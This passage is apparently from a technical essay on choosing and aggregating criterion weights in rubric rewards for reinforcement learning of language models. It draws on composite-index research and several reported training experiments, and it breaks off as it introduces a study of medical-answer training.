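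Principal component analysis finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation across countries. In the simplest version, an indicator's weight is its share in that combination, so indicators that move together get high weights and an indicator that moves alone gets a low one. Nardo and colleagues say that these weights deal with overlap and do not measure importance. The weights can also be unstable. In the Technology Achievement Index, the weight of university enrolment was 0.18 under one method of extracting the factors and 0.02 under another. In a medical rubric, principal component analysis could give high weights to the criteria for five stock disclaimers that always appear together, and a low weight to the only criterion about the dose.

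"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each country the weights that make it look best relative to the others. Its defenders say governments can't complain of unfair weights, since any others would have lowered their scores. Even with each weight held within a narrow range, Finland, the United States and Sweden all got the maximum score of 1. Without such limits, nearly every country can get a 1. If the method were applied to yes-or-no verdicts without limits on the weights, any answer that met at least one criterion would get full marks, because all the weight could go on that criterion. Group-relative training would then have almost no differences in score to learn from.

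Correlation-based rubric weights come from a model of error. Shen and colleagues treat each verdict as a noisy signal of which answer is better, and reduce the weights of correlated criteria because shared noise doesn't average out. The weights don't depend on what the criteria are about. If two criteria are equally variable and uncorrelated with the others, they get the same weight even if one concerns the dose and the other a heading.

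Weights can also come from regression on an outcome. Nardo and colleagues repeat a standard objection, which is that nobody would need an index if a single measure captured the concept. The objection is weaker for rubrics, because people can say which of two answers they prefer but can't do so for every answer in a training run. A developer could collect a sample of such verdicts and fit the weights in

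$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (g_{ik} - g_{jk})}}$$

The difficulty is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per weight before it beats equal weights, by a rule of thumb discussed below. With 7.5 criteria per prompt, each prompt would need well over 100 human comparisons. Fitting one number for each of the four labels would be far more practical, since it needs 60 to 80 comparisons in all. Either way, the weights would reproduce the raters' tastes, including any liking for length or a confident tone.

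### What a year of life costs in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index gives equal weights to health, education and income. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) works out the trade-offs this implies by calculating how much extra income per person would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year.

Since 2010, the index has been the cube root of the product of its three parts. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, give the limits that put each part on a scale from 0 to 1. Life expectancy $L$ starts at 20 years, and income $y$, which enters as a logarithm, starts at $163. Setting the change in the index to zero gives the price of a year:

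$$\text{price} = \frac{y \,\ln(y/163)}{L - 20}$$

The Human Development Index implicitly puts a price on an extra year of life expectancy, measured in income per person. The price is 50 cents in a country with an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, and about $8,850 in one with $80,000 and 76 years. Ravallion's own figures range from 51 cents in Zimbabwe to about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average incomes differed only 460-fold. Zimbabwe could therefore lose a year of life expectancy, gain 52 cents of income per person and still rise in the index.

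The weights are equal, so they cancel out of the price, which depends only on the scales and the formula. If the index were a plain average, as it was before 2010, with the same limits, a year of life would cost about 10% of income everywhere, or $18 in the poorer country. Both versions have equal weights, yet the price of a year of life in that country differs between them by a factor of 36.

The United Nations office that publishes the index defended it in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, where Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be) rather than welfare. On this view, the price of a year of life only reflects how much health adds to capabilities compared with income. Extra income adds very little in a rich country, so the price is high there. He also defended the move away from a plain average, under which a country hit by an HIV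 epidemic would have no more reason to prioritize health than before.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that a trade-off is just the ratio of two marginal weights, so calculating it can't be improper. He also pointed out that praising a formula for limiting substitution is already a claim about trade-offs. He seems right. Rodríguez's reply changes what the trade-off means, but a government that uses the index to judge its progress still faces it.

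Ravallion proposed another formula, based on work by Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds its trade-offs more sensible than those of the official index but its rankings less so. According to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, the rival formulas rank most countries similarly. An index can therefore rank existing countries sensibly while implying trade-offs that few people would defend. The trade-offs matter more in a rubric reward, because training pushes the model towards whatever raises the reward most easily.

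Equal weighting is often presented as neutral, but Nardo and colleagues argue that it is still a judgement about weights. Tofallis, in *An Automatic-Democratic Approach to Weight Setting for the New Human Development Index*, calls it the "agnostic" option and says it bypasses the problem of choosing. Whether weights are equal also depends on the level at which the designer applies them. Education has a third of the weight in the Human Development Index but contains two measures of schooling, so each has half the weight of life expectancy. Klugman and Kovacevic note that under the index's newer formula, a geometric mean, multiplying a part by a constant leaves the rankings unchanged, whereas in a plain average it changes that part's weight. But the designers still have to choose each part's lower limit, and the dollar value the index implies for an extra year of life depends heavily on the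 $163 limit for income.

### The case for simple weights

If the aim is prediction, equal weights have a strong record. In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining the same information about people. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
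|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights predicted better than the judges, provided each had the right sign. Regression did clearly best only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where it had 861 patients and 11 test scores. For the grades it had 10 variables and only 90 students, too few students to estimate the weights well. Dawes cites a rule of 15 to 20 cases per weight, based on other researchers' computer simulations, which would mean at least 150 students.

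Simple weights do well because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to give similar results. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate at 0.80. So accuracy changes little near the best weights, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum".

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to bound the loss from using equal weights. He assumed $k$ uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave each a weight of 0.5 instead. He concluded that the expected loss is below $k/96$ of the variance in the outcome, but his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, and the correct figure is $k/48$. The loss is still modest, at about 4% for two predictors and 6% for three.

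These results depend on conditions that rubrics often fail to meet. The rubric writer has to know whether a higher or lower value of each variable is better, which is usually easy for a criterion. The variables also need equal variances, which yes-or-no verdicts rarely have. Standardising would equalise them, but it would give a criterion that 95% of answers meet 2.3 times the weight of one that half of them meet, and it would fail for a saturated criterion, whose variance is zero. The variables also shouldn't correlate negatively. Wainer limits his advice to people interested solely in prediction.

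McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that real decisions usually violate the condition on correlation. If one option is at least as good on everything and better on something, any positive weights will favour it, so nobody needs a formula. The weights matter when each option is better at something, and among such options good qualities tend to correlate negatively. Suppose two qualities correlate at −0.93 and their true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights then capture only about 12% of the variance in the true scores. McClelland shows that, at this correlation, ignoring the less important quality is better than weighting both equally once the other's true weight exceeds 0.58.

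Likewise, a sampled answer that meets every criterion another one meets, plus one more, scores higher under any positive weights. But the bicarbonate answers B and C each meet criteria that the other misses, so the weights alone determine which scores higher. High average agreement between two sets of weights may come mostly from pairs that any positive weights would rank the same way.

### Five criteria that count as one

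Equal weights can also count one concern twice, as they did in Dawes's best-known example of their use. In the 1970s, officials in Denver were arguing over which bullet the police should use, based on how well it stops an attacker, how likely it is to injure someone seriously, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. They couldn't agree on weights, so two researchers suggested equal ones, and the city adopted the resulting choice of bullet. But the ballistics experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding injury effectively got two thirds of the weight and stopping power one third.

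Rubrics can easily have the same fault. Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and the rubric looks like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against the combination because of bleeding | 4 | yes | no |
| Recommends talking to a doctor | 1 | no | yes |
| Suggests asking a health professional | 1 | no | yes |
| Advises checking before taking any new medicine | 1 | no | yes |
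| Encourages contact with the user's clinic | 1 | no | yes |
| Ends with a referral to medical care | 1 | no | yes |
| **Total** | **9** | **4** | **5** |

Answer X gives only the warning. Answer Y says the combination is usually fine but tells the user to check with the clinic's doctor first. Y wins by 5 points to 4, because the warning has four times the weight of any other line but five separate lines reward the referral. If those five lines were merged into one with a weight of 1, X would win by 4 points to 1.

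When criteria always receive identical verdicts, their weights add up, so five criteria with a weight of 1 work exactly like one with a weight of 5. Near-duplicates have almost the same effect. If the five verdicts are equally variable and each pair correlates at 0.8, their sum varies as much as a single criterion with a weight of √(5 + 20 × 0.8) ≈ 4.6. The correction that Shen and colleagues use would cut the five criteria's combined weight from 5 to about 2.4, assuming the other criteria are unrelated to them and equally variable. Multiplying by the full inverse of the correlation matrix would cut it to about 1.2.

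Correlated criteria, such as giving the right dose and giving the reason for it, aren't always duplicates. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* suggests identifying redundant criteria by meaning rather than by correlation. A criterion is redundant if removing it changes only how the points are allocated and not what the rubric evaluates. Criteria that merely depend on each other, such as "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests", are not redundant under this test.

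*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because agreement between roles may indicate importance, and merging them would reduce their influence. This argument is weaker than it would be for separate people, because roles played by one model can all repeat the same habit, and recommending a doctor could easily be one. If the repetition does reflect importance, the rubric's author can merge the five lines into one with a weight of 5, which readers can see and dispute.

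## How much does changing the weights change what a model learns?

Merging five referral criteria into one can change which of two answers scores higher, but it doesn't necessarily change the trained model. The policy learns from differences between its own answers, so if the new weights rank those answers much as the old ones did, training should produce a similar model. In published experiments, changing the weights has sometimes made almost no difference and sometimes determined whether reinforcement learning helped. In one experiment, a criterion's score fell sharply after its weight went up.

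### The best answer under a weighted sum

Suppose a policy can answer a question in three styles, and the judge scores each from 0 to 1 on accuracy and clarity. The technical style gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity, the simple style gets 0.2 and 0.9, and the balanced style gets 0.65 on both. With a weight of $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on clarity, the rewards are $0.2 + 0.7w$ for technical, $0.9 - 0.7w$ for simple and 0.65 for balanced.

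| Weight on accuracy | Technical | Balanced | Simple | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.340 | 0.650 | 0.760 | Simple |
| 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.650 | 0.620 | Balanced |
| 0.60 | 0.620 | 0.650 | 0.480 | Balanced |
| 0.64 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.452 | Balanced |
| 0.65 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.445 | Technical |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.650 | 0.340 | Technical |

The balanced style earns the highest reward when $w$, the weight on accuracy, is between about 0.36 and 0.64. Raising $w$ from 0.40 to 0.60 therefore doesn't change which style is best, but raising it from 0.64 to 0.65 makes the technical style the best and cuts the clarity score from 0.65 to 0.2. The two styles have almost the same reward at that point, so a developer who watched only the average reward would not notice the switch.

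Raising a criterion's weight can never lower its score at the optimum. Let $x$ be the list of criterion scores for the best policy under weights $w$, and $x'$ the list for the best policy under weights $w'$. Each policy is best under its own weights, so $w \cdot x \ge w \cdot x'$ and $w' \cdot x' \ge w' \cdot x$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w' - w)\cdot(x' - x) \ge 0$$

Raising the weight on one criterion and changing nothing else cannot lower the best policy's score on that criterion. If the score falls in an experiment, either training did not reach the best policy or the evaluation measured something different from the reward.

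If the balanced style's score drops to 0.5 on both criteria, its reward is 0.5 at every weight, while the better of the other two styles always gets at least 0.55. No choice of weights then selects the balanced style, even though neither of the others beats it on both criteria.

The effect of changing the weights depends on the shape of the trade-off curve, which shows the best clarity available at each level of accuracy. If the curve bulges outwards, the set of achievable scores is convex and every point on the curve is best under some weights, so changing the weights slides the optimum along the curve. On a quarter circle of radius 1, for example, the optimum is 0.71 on both criteria under equal weights, and 0.83 on accuracy and 0.55 on clarity when accuracy has a weight of 0.6. If the curve bends inwards, the weighted sum is always highest at one of the ends. On a straight line from (1,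 0) to (0, 1), every point ties under equal weights, and the slightest change moves the optimum to one end.

A policy can also use the technical style half the time and the simple style the other half. It then averages 0.55 on both criteria, which beats the lowered balanced style. Mixing makes the set of achievable averages convex, but this is little help to a person who receives one answer, which will be either hard to follow or inaccurate. Equal weights also don't ensure an even mix, because every mixture of the two styles earns 0.55, including a policy that is always technical.

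Real training covers thousands of prompts, each with its own switching points. If each prompt had one switching point, and these were spread evenly over all possible weights, raising a weight by 0.05 would change the best answer on about 5% of prompts, or about 10% if each had two. Average scores could then change smoothly with the weights even though individual answers changed abruptly.

### The policy cliff

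*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of the jump. The proof treats writing as a series of choices of the next token (a word or part of one). The value of a choice is the expected total reward from making it and then continuing in the best way. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 per token. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so values change continuously with the reward.

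A tiny change in the reward can change the best policy a lot. Suppose several tokens tie for the highest value, and the value of one then rises by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Xu works backwards from the new values to find a reward function that produces them, and it differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$. The best policy now always picks the token whose value rose. If the old policy chose evenly among $m$ tied tokens, $(m-1)/m of its probability has moved to that token, however small $\varepsilon$ was. That is half the probability with two tied tokens and 90% with ten.

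Ties are common when many different answers earn the same reward, as when only the final result counts. But the theorem describes a policy that maximises the reward exactly, and training usually stops well short of that. Many training methods also add a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). The best policy then chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(a)$ is the option's value and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Xu proves that the share of probability that moves is at most $\delta/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$, so a small change in the reward can have only a small effect.

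In the example with three styles (and the original balanced style), raising the weight on accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 increases the share of technical answers from 35% to 69% when $\alpha$ is 0.05. When $\alpha$ is 0.005, the same change increases the share from 0.2% to more than 99.9%. The larger $\alpha$ makes the shift more gradual, but the policy keeps giving some answers with a lower reward.

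Xu's perturbation test used a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, trained on safety, human-values and general prompts with a separate reward model for each. Two versions differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but their scores differed considerably across safety and human-values benchmarks. A third version, whose training left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, also scored very differently from the first.

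This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The test changed a reward model's judgements rather than a weight, and "slight" is not quantified. The test also compared only one trained model per setting, and Xu acknowledges that random noise in training can produce different policies.

The size of a weight can matter little. For example, Xu discusses a reward from Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the reasoning misses a requested length. Even with this small penalty per token, their model learned to match the requested lengths, and it was more accurate than a baseline with a hard token limit.

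Suppose group-relative training uses this reward, and four correct answers miss the target length by 0, 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Their rewards run from 1 down to 0.91, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty ten times larger would give the same advantages, because it only rescales the differences between their rewards. The size of the penalty matters once some answers are wrong. If it were above about 0.0033 per token, a wrong answer of the right length would score higher than a correct one that missed by 300 tokens.

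### Equal weights against weights written by a model

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three models with equal weights and again with weights that GPT-4o wrote for the criteria. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | GPT-4o's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 43.49 | 43.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.98 | 58.01 | 58.64 |
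| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.42 | 65.47 | 66.36 |

Training added 8 to 12 points, and the choice of weights changed the average by less than 1 point. The largest gap on any single benchmark was about 2 points, on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the largest model. GPT-4o's weights did better on all six benchmarks for both Qwen3 models, but the six results for each Qwen3 model come from only two comparisons between trained models. Four of the benchmarks tested a model trained on general prompts, and the other two tested one trained on science prompts.

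The reward formula may have reduced the effect of changing the weights. The judge compared answers in pairs and scored them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The answer with the higher weighted total earned 2 points for a clear win or 1 for a narrow one, and the other lost the same number. New weights could therefore affect the reward only by changing which answer won or whether the win was clear or narrow.

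Even without this rounding, the updates may be similar, because different weighted sums tend to agree. The table below gives the advantages of the four bicarbonate answers from the first section under the original weights, equal weights, and the original weights with the right dose raised from 5 to 10.

| Answer | Original weights | Equal weights | Right dose worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right dose, nearly complete | +1.37 | +1.18 | +1.36 |
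| B: recommends all 780 mEq | +0.13 | +0.51 | −0.23 |
| C: right dose, no working | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.30 |
| D: no dose | −1.45 | −1.52 | −1.42 |

Both new sets of advantages correlate with the original at 0.97 or more, because A is far ahead and D far behind in every column. But equal weights almost quadruple the advantage of B, the dangerous answer, while doubling the weight of the right dose makes it negative. If most groups look like this one, changing the weights will barely affect benchmark averages but will change what the model learns from the middling answers.

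Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *RUBAS* on AI agents, models that act through tools such as web search and file systems. Their reward has four parts: whether the agent uses tools safely, passes safe inputs to them, gives a safe final response, and helps the user. Programs check all the criteria except refusals, which a judge model decides. They trained three models with fixed weights for the four parts and again with weights that a language model wrote for each task.

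Fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than the written weights did. Scores for ordinary tool use ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 higher. These differences are small compared with how much training improved Qwen3-8B, whose average risk score fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. But the 3.0-point difference came from GLM-4.7-Flash, where training with fixed weights lowered the risk score only from 37.1% to 28.2%. With the written weights, that improvement would have been about a third smaller.

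### Weights that change the order of priorities

In *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026), the choice of weights determined whether a stage of reinforcement learning was useful. The task was to write hospital orders, such as a drug with its dose and frequency. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from worked examples and then trained with GRPO on harder cases. The reward combined three scores, each +1 or −1, for the format, the reasoning and the final answer.

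The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's orders that match the reference with the share of reference orders that the model found. ClinicalBench was not part of the training data.

| Format : reasoning : answer | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
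| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |

Reinforcement learning improved all three scores with weights of 1:3:6, lowered two of them with equal weights, and lowered all three with weights of 1:6:3. Hou and colleagues suggest that too much weight on reasoning produces plausible chains of thought but worse answers.

The arithmetic of the weights supports this. Under 1:3:6, the answer counts for more than format and reasoning combined, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Reasoning affects the ranking only when two answers are both right or both wrong, and format only when the reasoning verdicts also match. Weights of 1:2:4 or 1:3:100 would rank all eight combinations of verdicts the same way. Under 1:6:3, sound reasoning with a wrong answer scores higher than flawed reasoning with a right one. Under equal weights, those two cases tie if both have the correct format. That is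 likely, because the model had already learned the format from the worked examples.

Both alternatives therefore changed the ranking of priorities, whereas a move from 1:3:6 to 1:3:8 would have changed only the sizes of the advantages. The F1 score also measures only the orders themselves, so it favours weights that prioritise the answer. A hospital that wanted doctors to be able to check the reasoning would need to score that separately before choosing between these weights.

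The scores are averages over three runs, which makes the 4-point gap on ClinicalBench more credible. The gaps of about 1 point on the private data are less reliable, and all the results come from one small model.

### When more weight came with a lower score

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts in a standard notation. Programs calculated 38 measures of each flowchart, so judge error could not affect the measurements. Sixteen measures covered syntax (whether the flowchart follows the notation's rules), 15 covered readability, and 7 covered fidelity (how closely it matches a reference flowchart).

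A valid flowchart received a weighted average of its three scores as its reward, and an invalid one usually received −1. The training method was similar to GRPO, with four outputs per prompt. The paper's 48 configurations come from 24 trained models, one for each combination of two model families, two starting points and six rewards. Each model was run with and without a grammar constraint, which was not used during training.

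The results below are for models that had first learned from example flowcharts. Each cell gives the syntax, readability and fidelity scores, averaged over the valid outputs for 105 test descriptions.

| Weights (syntax : readability : fidelity) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1, first run | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 |
| 1 : 1 : 1, second run | 0.869, 0.923, 0.592 | 0.876, 0.922, 0.584 |
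| 3 : 1 : 1 | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 |
| 1 : 1 : 3 | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 |

Llama's syntax score was 0.662 when syntax had triple weight, compared with 0.926 in the first equal-weight run. Its readability and fidelity scores also fell when each had triple weight. By contrast, Qwen's syntax score hardly changed when syntax had triple weight (0.888 to 0.881), and its readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.946 when readability had triple weight.

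Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a reward dominated by syntax carries little information when the sampled flowcharts have similar syntax, so the updates become noisy. The other is that all three scores depend on the same flowchart, so concentrating on one score disrupts the structure that the other two depend on. They conclude that equal weights should be the default.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the fall. If the sampled flowcharts have identical syntax scores, that part of the reward cancels and the other two decide the ranking. If the syntax scores differ slightly, the differences are real, because a program calculated them. Disrupting the shared structure would explain lower readability and fidelity scores better than lower syntax scores, which had most of the weight.

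Scoring both Llama models with the syntax-heavy formula is a more direct test. The model trained on it gets $0.6 \times 0.662 + 0.2 \times 0.884 + 0.2 \times 0.551 = 0.68$. The first equal-weight model gets 0.86 and also produced more valid flowcharts (102 against 82). The syntax-heavy reward therefore gives the better model a higher score, but training on that reward did not produce a model nearly as good. The same is true of Llama's other two unequal rewards. The inequality for weighted sums also suggests that training fell short of the optimum, since at a true optimum the extra weight could not have lowered the syntax score.

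The two equal-weight runs show how unstable this training was. They used the same formula in separately written code, but Llama's syntax scores differed by 0.057. When Llama started without the example flowcharts, the same two rewards gave syntax scores 0.175 apart, at 0.664 and 0.839. The lower-scoring run got 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546 on the three measures, almost the same as the collapsed syntax-heavy run, so Llama can collapse with equal weights too.

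The paper's significance tests compare two trained models across the test descriptions and show convincingly that those two models differ. Showing that the weights caused the difference would have required repeating the training several times under each set of weights. Given the reported runs, the drop to 0.662 is better evidence that training Llama this way is unreliable than that extra weight on syntax is harmful.

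Qwen's results are easier to interpret because its paired equal-weight runs differed by only 0.012 and 0.020 on syntax. Tripling the weight on readability lowered its syntax score from 0.888 to 0.812, a drop several times larger than either difference. This looks like a real trade-off, since a simple flowchart is easy to read but may break some of the notation's rules. Without the example flowcharts, however, the same change gave a syntax score of 0.869, compared with 0.875 and 0.895 for equal weights, so the size of the trade-off seems to depend on the starting point.

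The penalty for invalid flowcharts is also a kind of weight. Changing it from −1 to 0 made no significant difference to Llama, but Qwen began to produce nearly the same simple structure for every description. Its syntax score fell to 0.750, with a standard deviation of 0.002, while its readability score rose to 0.964. The paper suggests that the penalty had kept the outputs varied. But under equal weights, the repeated structure averages 0.75, which is lower than the 0.79 averaged by the model trained with the penalty. Here too, training may have settled on an easy pattern that was not the best available.

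### Changes that averages hide

Changing the weights can change a model's answers substantially while leaving its benchmark average almost the same. Huang and colleagues compared fixed weights with a method that shifts weight during training towards criteria the model still fails. On general prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 8.69 out of 10 across all criteria with fixed weights and 8.70 with shifting ones. But on the criteria that were hardest for the untrained model, the average rose from 4.27 to 4.56 and the pass rate from 29.4% to 34.5%. The answers also became about a third shorter. The easy criteria averaged about 9.4 under both methods and dominated the total, so the improvement on the hard ones had little effect on the overall average.

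Loye and colleagues made a larger change by removing one part of the agent reward at a time, which is the same as setting its weight to zero. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Part removed | Safety score | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Safe final response | 72.1 | almost unchanged |
| Safe use of tools | 78.4 | almost unchanged |
| Safe inputs to tools | 90.3 | 75.7 |
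| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing the checks on tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points, even though they are meant to make the agent safer. This doesn't contradict the inequality for weighted sums, which applies to the criterion in the reward and not to a separate benchmark. The checks also teach the agent to give tools correct inputs, and without them its tool-use score fell by 3.8 points. A developer who averaged the safety and tool-use scores would get 83.0 without the checks and 81.8 with them, and might drop the checks without noticing that the agent had become worse at using tools.

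## What happens when easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one?

Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model that a criterion is "Essential" if omitting it invalidates the response. A weighted sum doesn't enforce that definition, because points on easier criteria can make up for the omission. The total can then hide the failure, just as averaging a safety score with a tool-use score can hide a loss on one of them. Experiments from 2026 show that policies learn to compensate in this way in medicine, but the results conflict on which other aggregation rule works better.

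### How index builders limit compensation

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, point out that in a sustainability index built as a weighted sum, clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water. They measure compensation by the substitution rate, which is how much indicator $r$ must rise to make up for losing one unit of indicator $j$. For an index $I$, it is

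$$S_{jr} = \frac{\partial I/\partial x_j}{\partial I/\partial x_r}$$

In a weighted sum, a country can make up for losing one point on indicator $j$ by gaining $w_j/w_r$ points on indicator $r$, however badly it does on $j$. Munda and Nardo conclude that the weights in a sum should come from questions about trade-offs. Experts would adjust one score until two countries seemed equally good, and $N-1$ such ties would determine $N$ weights.

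A rubric for responding to someone with chest pain might include telling them to call an ambulance, alongside some minor criteria. If no number of minor criteria should make up for omitting that advice, a summed score must give it more weight than all the minor criteria combined.

Index builders also use several other rules. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, each raised to the power of its weight. The Human Development Index has used one since 2010, with the disputed trade-offs described earlier. The geometric mean's substitution rate is $(w_j/w_r)(x_r/x_j)$, which grows as the score on $j$ gets worse. The OECD handbook notes that this gives a country more reason to work on its weakest area. A minimum counts only the worst score. A threshold gives no credit unless an essential score is high enough.

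The last alternative is to rank by pairwise comparison, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century voting theorist Condorcet. For each pair of countries, the rule adds up the weights of the indicators on which each country does better. Munda and Nardo argue that weights can represent importance only under rules of this kind. The drawback is that these rules ignore the size of each difference.

Suppose a judge scores two answers about chest pain from 0 to 1 on urgency, explanation and clarity, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A polished answer gets 1 on explanation and clarity but 0.2 on urgency, because it only hints at emergency care in its last paragraph. A middling answer gets 0.5 on all three criteria.

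| Rule | Polished answer | Middling answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | **0.52** | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.38 | **0.50** |
| Minimum | 0.20 | **0.50** |
| Zero unless urgency reaches 0.4, otherwise the sum | 0 | **0.50** |
| Pairwise comparison (weight in favour) | 0.4 | **0.6** |

Only the sum ranks the polished answer higher, but the results of two of the other rules depend on urgency having a large weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the polished answer wins the pairwise comparison by 0.6 to 0.4, and its geometric mean rises to 0.53. Munda and Nardo's "non-compensatory" rule stops a huge lead on one indicator from counting for more than a narrow one, but several minor indicators can still outweigh an essential one.

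### The same rules with yes-or-no verdicts

Most rubric rewards use verdicts of 0 or 1, which makes some of these rules identical. The geometric mean and the minimum both become 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Pairwise comparison becomes the weighted sum. The weight of the criteria on which answer $i$ is better, minus the weight of those on which answer $j$ is better, is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(g_{ik} - g_{jk})$$

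This is also the difference between their weighted totals, so a developer who switched to pairwise comparison would get exactly the same ranking.

The four bicarbonate answers from the first section illustrate the remaining options. In the last two columns, a gate sets the reward to 0 unless the answer recommends the right first dose.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Advantage | All criteria must hold | Gate on the dose | Advantage |
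|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right dose, nearly complete | 0.78 | +1.37 | 0 | 0.78 | +1.46 |
| B: recommends all 780 mEq | 0.48 | +0.13 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
| C: right dose, no working | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.43 | +0.40 |
| D: no dose | 0.09 | −1.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |

Requiring every criterion gives all four answers the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. The gate puts B and C in the right order, but it gives B and D the same reward, so B gets no credit for its calculation. If all four answers had the wrong dose, the gate would give them all the same reward and the policy would again learn nothing.

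Probabilities avoid this problem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, faced it before rubric rewards were common. They had one learned reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For such a model, $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is the estimated probability that a person would prefer an answer to a reference answer, where $r$ and $r^{\text{ref}}$ are the two answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. They summed the logarithms of these probabilities:

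$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Because $u$ is a sum of log-probabilities, it equals the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Ranking answers by $u$ gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and the other has 45% and 99%. The raw scores are log-odds, which sum to 4.39 for both answers (2.20 + 2.20 and −0.20 + 4.60), so the two tie. The transformed reward instead reflects the product of the probabilities, 0.81 and 0.45, and so favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also gives little reward for improving a property that is already good. Going from 99% to 99.9% on one property makes an answer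 ten times as likely under the raw reward (at a standard setting), but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with each reward. The transformed version did better at every tested strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, while training on the raw sum usually sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness. A rubric reward could use the same formula if the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts of 0 or 1, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

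### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the fullest test of compensation in rubric training. It trained the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts for 300 updates, sampling eight answers per prompt and repeating each main setting three times. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the finished models.

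The paper measures coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-written consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These include whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

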